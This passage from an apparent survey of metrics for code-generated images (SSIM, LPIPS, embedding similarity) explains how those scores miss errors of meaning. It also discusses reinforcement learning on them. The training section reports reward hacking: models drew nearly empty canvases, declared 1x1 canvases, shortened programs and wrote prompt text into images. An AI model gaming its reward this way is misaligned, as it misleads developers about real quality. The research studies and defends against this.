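| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.874 | 0.459 | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 0.716 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.904 | 0.752 | 0.017 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.923 | 0.861 | 0.008 |

The models rank in the same order on both versions of SSIM, but Claude Opus 4.8 scores almost as high as GPT-5.5 on local SSIM and far lower on whole-image SSIM. Much of each picture is probably plain background, where the local windows match perfectly and raise the average. Whole-image SSIM avoids this because it doesn't average over windows, but it also loses the local structure that SSIM was designed to capture. Like MSE, it doesn't change if the pixels of both images are shuffled in the same way.

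Local and whole-image SSIM can also rank models differently. On the same 50 web pages, GPT-5.5 without the tools had a local SSIM of 0.676, just above the 0.672 of GLM-5.2 with them. On whole-image SSIM, GLM-5.2 led by 0.724 to 0.712, and it also had the lower MSE. The gaps are small enough to be chance, but if a paper reported only one kind of SSIM, the choice would determine which model ranked first.

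### LPIPS settings

Yang and colleagues use the AlexNet version of LPIPS, which takes pixel values from −1 to 1. They supply values from 0 to 1 and switch on an option that converts them. Without the conversion, black would enter the network as mid-grey and white would stay white, so all text would have half its contrast. LPIPS normalises its activations, which may partly hide the mistake, so the scores would change but could still look plausible.

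Image size affects the LPIPS score because the network's filters cover a fixed number of pixels. Shrinking a screenshot from 1,920 to 512 pixels wide makes a letter 12 pixels tall about 3 pixels tall. LPIPS then compares grey smudges instead of letter shapes, so it is less sensitive to wrong words. Shrinking also reduces a four-pixel shift to about one pixel, which makes the score less sensitive to misplaced elements. For embedding similarity, Yang and colleagues avoid shrinking by cutting large images into overlapping tiles of 448 by 448 pixels.

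### How failed renders enter the average

A benchmark can count failed renders as zero, either directly or by multiplying by the success rate, or it can leave them out. Leaving them out can reverse a ranking, as in this invented test with six easy pages and four hard ones:

| | Easy pages | Hard pages | Average without failures | Average with failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
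| Model B | 0.85 | no image | 0.85 | 0.51 |

Model A is better on every page, but Model B has the higher average score if failed renders are left out, because it fails on the hard pages. Comparing the models only on pages that both rendered ranks them correctly, 0.90 to 0.85, but ignores the hard pages.

Whether failures are counted can also reverse real rankings. In the test by Yan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat Qwen3-VL-30B on SSIM by 0.33 to 0.12 with failures counted, but lost by 0.63 to 0.64 with them excluded.

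Chen and colleagues' results for Matlab charts show a larger reversal. The values below that exclude failures are calculated from their published averages and success rates.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Render success rate | 98% | 45% |
| SSIM with failures | 0.585 | 0.307 |
| SSIM without failures | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Model judges' score with failures | 64 | 38 |
| Model judges' score without failures | 65 | 85 |

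GPT-5.4 seems to draw much better charts when its code runs, though it may have succeeded mainly on the easier ones. Yan and colleagues defend leaving failures out, arguing that users care more about the final picture than about a few retries. This is a fair point for a model that usually succeeds, but at Qwen3-VL-30B's success rate of 19%, a user would need about five attempts on average, even if every attempt had the same chance of success. Its rate for hard diagrams was only 10%, and some of them may never render.

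LPIPS needs separate treatment because lower is better. Multiplying it by the success rate would give a perfect score of 0 to a model whose code never runs. Yan and colleagues' reported averages are consistent with assigning a distance of 1 to each failure. That value is a convention, since 1 isn't the maximum of LPIPS.

The success rate also depends on the set-up. Chen and colleagues added missing software packages to their test environment so that models wouldn't fail for lack of them. Yan and colleagues limited outputs to 8,192 tokens and didn't allow tools that repair broken SVG code.

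### Settings a paper must state

Even a careful description can omit settings. Yang and colleagues give the data range, the colour channels and the LPIPS network, but their description of the metrics doesn't give the window size for local SSIM or the image size for LPIPS. Publishing the scoring script is the surest way to supply such details. Where the reference image's source code exists, a benchmark can also measure the loss caused by the set-up alone by rendering that code with the test set-up and scoring the result against the reference image.

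For others to reproduce its scores, a paper must state:

- **Rendering:** the program and its version, the window size and resolution, whether the screenshot covers the whole page, the installed fonts, and the colour behind transparent areas.
- **Reference images:** whether the same program drew them, and what stands in for missing photographs.
- **Matching sizes:** whether the script crops, pads or stretches, the padding colour, and the final size.
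- **SSIM:** the library and version, the shape and size of the window, the data range, the grey conversion or colour channels, any shrinking, and the pooling method.
- **LPIPS:** the software version, the network, the input range, and the image size.
- **Failures:** what counts as one, the limits on time and length, whether models may retry or repair their code, the score for a failure, the success rate, and the averages with and without failures.

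## What errors of meaning do the scores miss?

SSIM and LPIPS average over an image without regard to what each part means, so they can miss small errors that change the meaning of a chart, equation or diagram. For example, an added minus sign can turn a profit into a loss, and an arrowhead at the wrong end of a line can reverse cause and effect.

The table shows how little such errors can lower mean SSIM in a hypothetical image of 800 by 600 pixels, where an 11-by-11 SSIM window fits in 466,100 positions. The last column shows how much mean SSIM would drop if every window that touches the changed area scored zero.

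| Change | Changed area in pixels | Windows affected | Drop in SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus sign left out | 8 by 2 | 216 | 0.0005 |
| One digit wrong on an axis | 7 by 10 | 340 | 0.0007 |
| Arrowhead at the wrong end | two areas of 10 by 8 | 720 | 0.0015 |
| Two legend colours swapped | two squares of 12 by 12 | 968 | 0.0021 |
| Legend moved to another corner | two areas of 120 by 60 | 18,200 | 0.0390 |

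Swapping the colours in the legend of a two-line chart mislabels both lines. Moving the legend to an empty corner doesn't change the data, but the score penalty could be about 19 times as large.

The network inside LPIPS was not trained to read text, so there is no particular reason to expect a missing minus sign to raise the score more than a missing speck of the same size.

### A reversed inequality

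Image2Struct, by Roberts and colleagues, uses as an example a physics equation that sets an upper limit on a quantity $S$. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, wrote "at least" instead of "at most", which turns the upper limit into a lower one. The paper lists no SSIM or LPIPS scores for this equation, but it gives three other image metrics. The table shows two of them, which both run from 0 to 1, and omits pixel similarity, which is 0 for every model listed.

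| Model | Difference from the reference | Inception similarity | Block earth mover's similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | one space missing | 0.986 | 0.810 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | inequality reversed, one subscript misread | 0.980 | 0.782 |
| Claude 3 Opus | a square added, one letter wrongly capitalised | 0.990 | 0.573 |
| IDEFICS2 | almost everything missing | 0.856 | 0.338 |

Gemini's copy has two errors but scores only 0.006 and 0.028 worse than GPT-4o's nearly perfect one. Inception similarity ranks Claude 3 Opus first, although an added square makes its formula wrong. Earth mover's similarity ranks the correct equation first, but by a margin so small that a slightly different font could easily erase it. A single equation can show that the metrics sometimes miss such errors, but not how often.

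### Geometry drawings that people reject

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TriGeoBench*, provide larger-scale evidence. They gave models geometry figures from Chinese school exams and asked for code in TikZ, a drawing language for LaTeX. People then inspected the drawings and accepted one only if it preserved the key objects, labels, geometric relations and visual structure. These are the results for five of the nine large models in the test:

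| Model | Render success rate | SSIM | Judged faithful by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 68.8% | 0.890 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.1% | 0.864 | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.2% | 0.863 | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.6% | 0.807 | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 93.5% | 0.807 | 12.8% |

LLaVA-OneVision has the highest SSIM of all nine models, but people accepted almost none of its drawings. Even if every failed render was counted as a rejection, the acceptance rate among drawings that rendered would be only about 6%, so failed renders don't explain the low acceptance. GPT-5.4 and Qwen2.5-VL have the same SSIM to three decimals, but people accepted GPT-5.4's drawings more than three times as often.

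SSIM still ranks most of the models much as the human verdicts do, but it badly misranks LLaVA-OneVision. Its rank correlation with those verdicts is 0.42 across all nine models and 0.88 without LLaVA-OneVision.

After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six smaller models on their figures, people accepted more drawings from all six, but SSIM fell for three. Llama-3.2-11B improved the most on rendering, from 28.7% to 88.0%, and its share of faithful drawings rose from 0.3% to 15.0%, but its SSIM dropped from 0.896 to 0.824.

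SSIM likely fell for three of the six models because their drawings before training left too much of the page blank. These three had the highest SSIM before training. They and LLaVA-OneVision also did worst on a measure of how far a model's drawings, taken together, differ from the reference figures. Drawings that contain too little would fit both results, since SSIM penalises omissions less than misplaced lines. The team did not report LPIPS.

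Geometry figures are especially vulnerable to small errors because small marks carry much of their meaning. For example, dashed lines mark the hidden edges of a three-dimensional shape, so replacing one with a solid line can change which face is in front. A point label placed beside the wrong corner makes the accompanying proof refer to the wrong angle.

### Chart edits that never happened

*Charts Are Not Images* (Li, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI systems can change a chart on request, for example by adding a title or removing a bar. Its benchmark, FigEdit, has over 30,000 edits to ten types of chart. The original charts are written in Vega, a format that describes a chart's data and style as text. The team made each target image by editing the Vega file and rendering the result.

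The tested systems take in a picture and return a picture, unlike most of the models discussed so far, which write code. GPT-4o rated each output from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the instruction. The table compares two of the systems, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image.

| Task | System | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All single edits | Imagen 4 | 0.773 | 0.409 | 1.58 |
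| | GPT-Image | 0.730 | 0.538 | 3.47 |
| Adding a title | Imagen 4 | 0.769 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| | GPT-Image | 0.728 | 0.53 | 4.91 |
| Adding a data point | Imagen 4 | 0.768 | 0.42 | 1.04 |
| | GPT-Image | 0.730 | 0.53 | 3.07 |
| Two edits in conversation | Imagen 4 | 0.718 | 0.492 | 1.35 |
| | GPT-Image | 0.673 | 0.526 | 4.59 |

Imagen 4 scores better than GPT-Image on both image metrics in every row, but the judge always rates GPT-Image higher. When the task was to add a title, Imagen 4's average rating from the judge was 1.00, the lowest possible, so the judge rated every attempt a failure.

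SSIM also barely changes with whether the edit succeeded. Across eight types of edit, GPT-Image's rating ranges from 2.70 to 4.91, but its SSIM ranges only from 0.728 to 0.734. For example, a title takes up a small part of a chart, so adding it correctly can't make up for slight changes everywhere else.

Despite its higher scores, Imagen 4 preserved little of the label text. Text-recognition software found only a 7% match between the text in its outputs and the target text, compared with 21% for GPT-Image.

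The ratings come from a model, not people, and some of the published figures are inconsistent. The average instruction-following ratings on single edits match the paper's breakdown by type of edit for Imagen 4 and GPT-Image, but not for two other systems. GPT-Image's average rating for preserving the rest of the chart is 1.71, but no type of edit in its breakdown is rated below 3.34.

### The right look with the wrong data

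When a model writes code, the renderer draws every letter cleanly, so a wrong chart can still look professional. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), a test of model judges, includes a chart whose text and styling match the reference but whose bars for "Morning Traffic" have the wrong heights. Suppose one bar on the 800-by-600 canvas is 40 pixels wide and 300 tall, and the copy is 5% too tall. The extra 15 pixels of height affect 1,250 of the windows SSIM compares, which lowers the score by less than 0.003.

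Checking words and colours separately doesn't solve this. *Beyond Static Charts* (2026) scores charts partly on how well their text and main colours match the reference, but notes that neither score verifies that each mark belongs to the right data. A chart could have all the right words and colours but label the imports line "Exports". *ChartAnchor* (2025) argues that visual similarity doesn't show whether the underlying data are correct, and extracts the generated chart's values for comparison.

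Even a careful reader cannot see some errors in the data. *What You See Is What You Get* (2026) notes that nearby values can land on the same pixel when an axis covers a large range. If an axis from 0 to 1,000,000 is 400 pixels tall, each pixel stands for 2,500, so 500,000 and 501,000 are less than half a pixel apart. Counting that difference as a mistake would be unfair, because the model could not read the exact value from the picture.

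### Correct pictures that lose points

It is just as easy to produce the opposite error, a large measured difference when the meaning has changed little or not at all. *Image Over Text* (2024), a paper on recognising formulas, compares rendered formulas pixel by pixel. In one example, the model leaves out a single $\alpha$, which shifts everything after it to the left, and the comparison marks all the shifted symbols as wrong. In another, the formula is correct, but an extra line break produces a large difference. SSIM would penalise these changes in much the same way.

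A difference in style can lower SSIM as much as an error in content. For the white canvas 512 pixels wide with one black vertical line, SSIM with unweighted windows is 0.991 if the copy draws the line two pixels thick instead of one, and 0.979 if the copy omits the line. The thicker line therefore lowers the score about 40% as much as the missing line. If a diagram has ten well-separated lines, a copy that draws them all one pixel too thick loses about four times as much as a copy that omits one of them.

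*Math-Vision Diagrams* (2026) argues that a mathematical diagram with correct geometry should not lose points for thicker strokes or different shading. It says that SSIM and LPIPS do not tolerate these differences, so it uses DISTS, which compares texture statistics over the whole image and was designed to tolerate them. But that tolerance could hide errors where shading carries meaning, as in a diagram that shades the region to be measured.

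Changes to a colour scale can also be either harmless or misleading. *ChatVis* (2025), which tests an AI agent that writes scripts for scientific visualisation, observes that two pictures with slightly different colour mappings get poor pixel scores although people find them very similar. But if the copy of a temperature map reverses the colour scale without updating the legend, hot areas appear cold. A metric that ignored colour mappings would miss this error, but penalising every change would also lower the scores of harmless variations.

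Researchers have known about the problem for years. *Sketch2code* (2019), a study of turning hand-drawn page layouts into websites, reports SSIM and MSE for 250 pages so that later work can compare results. It does not interpret the scores, explaining that slight structural differences that a person would consider harmless skew them greatly.

How much a design that differs from the reference should lower the score depends on the task. A designer who asks for an exact copy wants the style to match, including the font. *WebCraftBench* (2026) points out that when the user only describes what a page should do, there are often several valid ways to build it, so no single screenshot can serve as the right answer. In either case, a different font in a chart should lower the score less than a false value does, but neither SSIM nor LPIPS guarantees this.

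### Buttons, screen sizes and editable code

SSIM and LPIPS cannot show whether a button works. If a model reproduces a shop's page perfectly but doesn't connect the "Buy" button to anything, the screenshots are identical, so SSIM is 1 and LPIPS is 0. *UI2App* (2026) explains that screenshot tasks specify how an interface looks but not how it behaves, so it asks models to build working applications and tests both their appearance and the interactions that the screenshots imply.

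This limitation comes from the screenshot, not from SSIM or LPIPS in particular. *Cookie-Bench* (2026) reviews benchmarks that score a single picture of each page, some with similarity metrics and others with model judges, and notes that none can test interactive parts. *WebViSE* (2026) leaves out another benchmark's appearance score because that score uses only the first screenshot, which can't show effects that appear during scrolling, hovering or animation.

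Screenshots can still help if the test program interacts with the page before taking them. *Beyond Static Charts* puts an interactive chart into the state it needs to test, then compares the rendered result. *RefCraft* adds measurements in the browser, including whether controls change the page's state and whether the page handles abnormal content. However, *WebCraftBench* points out that a fixed list of actions leaves all other behaviour untested, and that when an AI agent does the clicking, a check may fail because the agent made a mistake.

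A page with a fixed width of 1,920 pixels can match the reference perfectly at that width, but a window 390 pixels wide, about the width of a phone, would show only the left fifth of it, and the reader would have to scroll sideways to see the rest. A page that rearranges itself to fit the window could produce the same screenshot at 1,920 pixels, so *RefCraft* also measures how pages respond to different window sizes.

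The scores also don't measure whether the code behind an image is usable. The simplest way to copy a drawing in SVG is to embed the reference image in the file, which gives perfect scores but leaves nothing to edit. Yang and colleagues therefore ban embedded images and traced bitmaps from their SVG task, so the agent has to build the drawing from shapes and paths.

Less extreme cases are harder to rule out. Suppose two scripts draw the same bar chart, one from a table of twelve monthly sales figures and the other from twelve rectangles with hand-typed coordinates. If the March figure changes, a user of the first script edits one number, while a user of the second has to work out the new bar height in pixels and perhaps redraw the axis. *3D-CoS* (2026), which has models write code for 3D objects, tests usefulness for editing with 100 tasks, each consisting of an image, an instruction and an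 existing 3D file.

### The unseen sides of a 3D object

A script for the modelling program Blender builds a whole object, but a picture shows only the surfaces that face the camera. The picture also flattens depth, so a mug's handle that floats slightly in front of the mug can look attached from the front.

Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *3DCodeBench*, found that such faults are common. They asked 12 models to write Blender scripts for 212 types of object, from crabs to bathroom sinks, and many scripts that ran successfully still produced disconnected or floating parts. Their benchmark compares pictures from four viewpoints around the object, and also compares the 3D shapes directly. One of the direct measures is Chamfer distance, which takes a set of points $P$ from one surface and $Q$ from the other and measures how far each point is from its nearest neighbour in the other set:

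$$\text{CD} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\delta(p,Q)^2 + \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\delta(q,P)^2 .$$

Here $\delta(p,Q)$ is the distance from $p$ to the nearest point of $Q$, and $\delta(q,P)$ is the distance from $q$ to the nearest point of $P$. Chamfer distance is zero for two identical sets of points, and it counts the back and underside of an object as much as the front.

Yang and colleagues used 100 of these objects to test coding agents, and the image scores sometimes didn't match the measures of shape. Without the team's extra vision tools, GPT-5.6-sol beat GPT-5.5 on both SSIM and LPIPS, with an LPIPS score of 0.121 against 0.149. But its Chamfer distance was 0.0157, against 0.0094 for GPT-5.5, so its shapes were further from the originals on average. A few badly wrong objects could account for this, because the formula squares the distances. GPT-5.6-sol did better than GPT-5.5 on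 another measure of shape, which compares the objects' features in a neural network for 3D data.

Disagreements like this were rare in that test. SSIM and Chamfer distance ranked the eight combinations (four agents, each with and without the tools) in the same order, except for this pair and one tie. With four cameras spaced evenly around a single object, most large errors are visible to at least one of them. But the cameras all looked down from 30 degrees above the horizontal, so they would miss most errors on the underside.

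Whole scenes are harder to judge from pictures because objects block one another and a small object near the camera can look the same as a large one far away. *LEGO-Anything* (2026), which tests how well coding agents rebuild 3D scenes, reports appearance and geometry as separate scores. Its appearance score is the share of pixels that closely match the reference. That share depends on the lighting, materials and camera as well as the geometry, so a scene with perfect geometry could score badly on appearance because a lamp is too dim.

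In *SceneWright*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare agents' scenes directly with the original 3D data. They gave agents pictures or video of 50 outdoor scenes, along with the camera positions, and asked for Blender code that puts everything in the right place at the right size. They warn that pictures can hide flawed geometry, and that some direct comparisons can miss errors in size. If a program first moves and scales what the agent built to fit the original, a house at half its proper size can still get full marks. The 11 models they tested differed far more in the positions and dimensions of what they built than in its surface appearance, so scoring appearance alone would have made the models seem much closer than they were.

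## What happens when a model is trained to raise an image-similarity score?

Developers also use image-similarity scores to train the models that write the code. The usual first step, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to reproduce existing programs token by token. It doesn't reward a different program that draws the same picture, and it counts a missing bracket that stops the file from rendering as one wrong token among thousands. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own programs and receives a reward based on the rendered images.

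### From a score to a training signal

The model cannot learn from the pixels by following a gradient back through the renderer, because it picks each token from a list of separate options. Most teams therefore use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs only a score for each finished image:

1. Sample several programs for the same reference image.
2. Render each program and compute its reward.
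3. Subtract the group's average reward to get each program's advantage.
4. Adjust the model so that programs with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If four programs receive rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are −0.3, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Adding the same constant to all four rewards would not change the advantages.

### Why a small flaw grows

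A metric that overrates nearly empty drawings does little harm to a benchmark if few models produce them. During training, however, the model generates a huge number of drawings, and GRPO reinforces the ones that score well, including any the metric overrates. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, sampled 64 programs for each of 32 images per step, or about a million programs in 500 steps. An overrated kind of drawing needs to appear only occasionally to be reinforced, and reinforcement makes it appear more often, so it is reinforced further.

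Some teams limit this drift by penalising the model for moving away from its original output probabilities. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the original probability of program $y$, $R(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Yan and colleagues used $\beta = 0.04$ to train Back2Struct. At that value, if the score overrates a drawing by 0.1, training would eventually multiply the odds of the model producing it by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12. Training usually stops well before this point, but some teams, including Rodriguez and colleagues, leave out the penalty.

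### Back2Struct's nearly empty drawings

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 73,000 diagrams and then ran GRPO on about 4,000, with four programs per image. They measured similarity with DINOv2 embeddings, not SSIM or LPIPS. At first they added this score to a bonus for code that rendered and a reward for matching the length of the reference code. The model drifted towards short programs that rendered reliably but drew almost nothing. Every valid file earned the bonus, and a blank canvas already resembled a mostly white diagram.

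Their final reward multiplies two terms and drops the one for length:

$$R = g \cdot q',$$

where $g$ is 1 if the code renders and 0 if it doesn't, and $q'$ is the similarity $q$ corrected for the blank-canvas baseline, so an empty page earns 0. These are the results for easy diagrams:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Added terms | Multiplied terms, baseline subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
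| Render success rate | 56.0% | 74.4% | 84.0% |
| DINOv2 similarity | 0.487 | 0.518 | 0.638 |
| SSIM | 0.379 | 0.443 | 0.580 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.596 |
| LPIPS, successful renders only | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The last row is a calculation that counts each failed render as a distance of 1.

With the added terms, SSIM and DINOv2 similarity rose, but LPIPS got worse. The SSIM and DINOv2 averages count failures to render as roughly zero, so replacing a failure with a nearly empty drawing raises them. The worse LPIPS is strong evidence that the drawings deteriorated. If the 56% of diagrams that rendered before had kept their average distance of 0.40, the additional 18% would need an average distance of 1.15 to explain the worse LPIPS, which is higher than the penalty for not rendering at all.

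The final reward improved every average, and it raised the success rate on hard diagrams from 27.0% to 55.0%. But most of the gain came from reliability. Over all 1,000 test diagrams, the model judge's average for successful renders fell from about 78 to 73, perhaps partly because harder diagrams now rendered. (The paper's separate table of successful renders gives Back2Struct an LPIPS of 0.40 on easy diagrams, which matches the model before reinforcement learning, not the final one.)

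### Which change helped?

The final reward multiplies the terms instead of adding them, but it also subtracts the baseline and drops the length term. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying, although Yan and colleagues say it does.

If a failed render already has a similarity of zero, the weighted sum of the render-success term $g$ and the similarity $q$, $w_r g + w_p q$, equals $g(w_r + w_p q)$, where $w_r$ and $w_p$ are the weights. Multiplying the two terms instead of adding them therefore only removes the fixed bonus $w_r$.

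In this invented group, two programs fail, one draws almost nothing and one makes a rough attempt. The blank-canvas baseline is 0.30, both weights are 1, and there is no length term. The table shows the advantages under four rewards.

| Program | Similarity | Added | Added, baseline subtracted | Multiplied | Multiplied, baseline subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails (two programs) | none | −0.73 | −0.61 | −0.23 | −0.11 |
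| Nearly empty | 0.30 | +0.58 | +0.39 | +0.08 | −0.11 |
| Rough attempt | 0.60 | +0.88 | +0.82 | +0.38 | +0.32 |

In this example, the nearly empty drawing becomes less likely only if both changes are made. In a group with one failure and similarities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80, either change alone would be enough. How much each change contributed to Back2Struct therefore depends on how often its programs failed. Measuring each contribution would take two more training runs, each with only one of the changes.

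The bonus for rendering can't explain the collapse by itself. When Yan and colleagues kept the bonus but replaced DINOv2 similarity with a language model's rating, the success rate stayed at about 56% on easy diagrams and fell slightly on hard ones, with or without the length term.

### Training directly on SSIM

In *Chart2SVG*, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn pictures of charts into SVG code, with SSIM as part of the reward. They averaged SSIM with PSNR and foreground overlap, the number of pixels that are non-background in both images divided by the number that are non-background in at least one. Smaller terms rewarded valid, compact code. They tested the 4-billion-parameter version on real-world charts from a collection it had not trained on.

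| Training | SSIM | LPIPS (lower is better) | Foreground overlap | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.467 | 0.626 | 0.377 | 2.6% |
| Reward without foreground overlap | 0.634 | 0.626 | 0.180 | 9.9% |
| Full reward | 0.695 | 0.576 | 0.264 | 0.5% |

Without the overlap term, training raised SSIM by 0.17, left LPIPS unchanged and nearly quadrupled failures, meaning outputs that didn't render or were more than 97% background. The model may have learned to leave lines out because SSIM penalises a missing line less than a misplaced one, but the paper doesn't separate nearly blank charts from those that failed to render.

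Foreground overlap fell even when training used the full reward, which included overlap. Cui and colleagues point out that a drawing can cover the right area and still have the wrong structure, so the higher overlap before training may not have meant better charts. The charts' data remained inaccurate, with the 8-billion-parameter version scoring 18% on numerical accuracy for bar charts, 13% for pie charts and 22% for line charts.

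None of the systems in this section used LPIPS as a reward. The attacks by Kettunen and colleagues show that optimisation can fool LPIPS, but those attacks changed individual pixels, and a model that writes shapes and text has much less freedom to change pixels individually.

### Tiny canvases, short programs and copied prompts

Rodriguez and colleagues trained models to write SVG with a weighted sum of pixel error, pixel error on outlines, DreamSim similarity and code length. For the pixel error, they first rescale each image to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that large plain areas count for less. The reward is 1 minus the MSE, with a floor of −1. For two images rescaled in this way, the MSE is $2(1-r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between their pixel values, so the reward comes to

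$$R_{\text{img}} = 1 - 2(1-r) = 2r - 1.$$

An attempt with a correlation of 0.3 scores −0.4 on this term. A blank canvas has no variance to rescale, but it scores 0 if the program sets all its pixels to 0. It could therefore beat a poor attempt on this term too, although the other terms may make up for the difference.

Rodriguez and colleagues describe three ways in which their models exploited the reward:

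- **Tiny canvases.** The model declared a canvas of 1 by 1 units. The scoring program used the declared size for both images, so it shrank the reference too and lost nearly all the detail. The team fixed this by always rendering at the reference's size.
- **Ever shorter programs.** The length term gave 0.75 to a program as long as the reference and 1 to one half as long, with no penalty for going shorter still. Programs shrank until the output became unusable. The most stable fix was to give the term a weight of only 0.1 early in training and raise it gradually.
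- **Copied prompts.** When the task was to draw from a description, the model wrote the description into the picture as text, which raised its CLIP similarity to the prompt. The team removed such text before scoring and added a model judge to the reward.

Looking at the outputs exposed these exploits, but subtler side effects show up only in metrics outside the reward. SSIM was not part of the reward. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 79.4 to 89.2 (out of 100) on test images similar to the training data, but fell on all three collections that the model had never seen:

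| Collection | SSIM before | SSIM after | DINO before | DINO after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 81.9 | 73.9 | 91.0 | 93.5 |
| Fonts | 88.9 | 88.1 | 91.1 | 93.7 |
| Icons | 88.3 | 81.6 | 85.2 | 90.0 |

The paper reports that every metric improved on emoji and fonts, but its table contradicts this for SSIM. The paper attributes the SSIM result on icons to slight misalignments of thin black strokes. That explanation is plausible, and LPIPS improved on all three collections. But DINO similarity is weak evidence of improvement, because the reward included DreamSim, which relies partly on DINO features.

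### Rewarding each stroke

A score for the finished picture gives every token in the program the same credit, including those that drew a misplaced arrow. *IR4RL* (Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues, 2026) renders the unfinished drawing after every command and rewards the change in similarity. If $F_j$ is the score after command $j$ and $F_0$ is the score of the empty canvas, command $j$ earns $\Delta_j = F_j - F_{j-1}$. For example, if the empty canvas scores 0.40, a correct box raises the score to 0.55, and a misplaced arrow then lowers it to 0.50, the box earns 0.15 and the arrow earns −0.05.

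These rewards add up to the final score minus the empty canvas's score, so a program that draws nothing earns no credit for progress. Each token gets credit for later changes too, but the credit shrinks by 10% with every token in between. Training adds this signal to the usual reward for the finished image.

For SVG, the underlying score was the rescaled pixel error from Rodriguez and colleagues. On a test set of illustrations, rewarding only the finished image improved LPIPS from 0.223 to 0.169, but SSIM fell from 0.897 to 0.890. Adding the stroke rewards improved LPIPS to 0.098 and SSIM to 0.942. In a forced-choice test, people preferred the resulting drawings to those from the finished-image reward alone 74.0% of the time, and to those from the model before reinforcement learning 92.7% of the time.

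### Comparisons in place of similarity scores

In *UI2Code^N*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) train a model to rebuild web pages from screenshots. For each screenshot, a model judge compares every pair of rendered attempts with the target. An attempt gets 1 point for rendering, 1 for each win and half a point for each tie, or −1 if it fails to render. With 16 attempts, the best can get 16 points, so merely rendering gives only a small advantage. When the task is to improve an earlier draft, an attempt that the judge rates below the draft gets 0.

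The team also tested simpler rewards from the same starting model. CLIP similarity made the model worse on both benchmarks than it had been before reinforcement learning. Separate ratings from a model judge helped somewhat, and the tournament helped most. To check for a likely exploit, the team counted page elements with hard-coded positions, which can make a page match a screenshot but also make it hard to adapt. The share of these elements fell from 0.7% to 0.5%.

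*IntroSVG* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates drawings from text, so it has no reference image. The team sampled five drawings for each of 10,000 prompts and had GPT-4o score them. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better drawing in each pair. A drawing that renders always beats one that doesn't, so a nearly empty drawing beats an ambitious one that fails to render, but it loses to any drawing GPT-4o scores clearly higher. Because the team collected the drawings before this stage, the model can't keep learning to exploit new weaknesses in GPT-4o's scoring as it trains, but it can still learn any bias already in the scores.

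### Measuring quality after training

A high similarity score is normally some evidence of a good drawing, because a model that has never trained on the metric has few other ways to score well. A model trained on the metric may have learned to raise its score without drawing better. In Chart2SVG, training without the overlap term still raised SSIM a lot but did not improve LPIPS.

Training on an image-similarity score can still improve a model's output. In *Visual-ERM*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that a reward based on DINO similarity rose quickly and then levelled off, which they interpret as reward hacking, meaning that the model raises the score without improving the output. But any reward with a maximum levels off as outputs approach it, so the levelling off is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. They also show a chart that scores above 0.99 despite errors in its colour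 bar, bubble positions and vertical axis. Even so, training on DINO similarity raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on ChartMimic, a separate benchmark for reproducing charts, from 67.7 to 76.5. Training with a reward model that Liu and colleagues had trained to list visual errors raised it to 79.5.

The most convincing independent check is to show people new reference images alongside outputs from before and after training, without saying which output is which, and to count failed renders as losses. The forced-choice test by Kaduri and colleagues is close to this. For charts, a program can also compare the data values. Another image metric helps only if it doesn't share features or weaknesses with the reward, and a model judge that supplied the reward isn't independent either.

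A measure also loses some of its independence when developers use it to decide when to stop training. In their comparison of rewards, Rodriguez and colleagues report the best test-set scores each run reached during training. A model that peaked early and then collapsed would look as good in that table as one that stayed at its peak.

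## Which other measures judge rendered output better?

SSIM and LPIPS do badly on many web pages because they compare each position only with the same position in the reference. The main alternatives compare a vector for the whole image, the elements on the page, the answers to questions about the picture, or the code. Another option is a model judge, which takes both pictures as input and rates them. Judges' ratings have agreed most closely with people's, but simpler measures rank models almost as well in some tests and are better for checking particular facts.

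### Embedding similarity

Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors $u$ and $v$ that an image encoder assigns to two pictures:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

CLIP and SigLIP learned to match pictures with their captions, so their vectors mostly capture what a caption would mention. DINOv2 learned from pictures alone, and its vectors capture more structure and detail. All three can compare two pages that don't line up.

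Encoders usually shrink the picture first, which makes small text illegible. *VCode* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of SigLIP that takes 384 by 384 pixel images. Squeezing a 1920 by 1080 pixel screenshot into that square leaves a 12-pixel-tall letter about 4 pixels tall and a fifth of its original width. The encoder can still detect a paragraph but probably not a wrong word in it.

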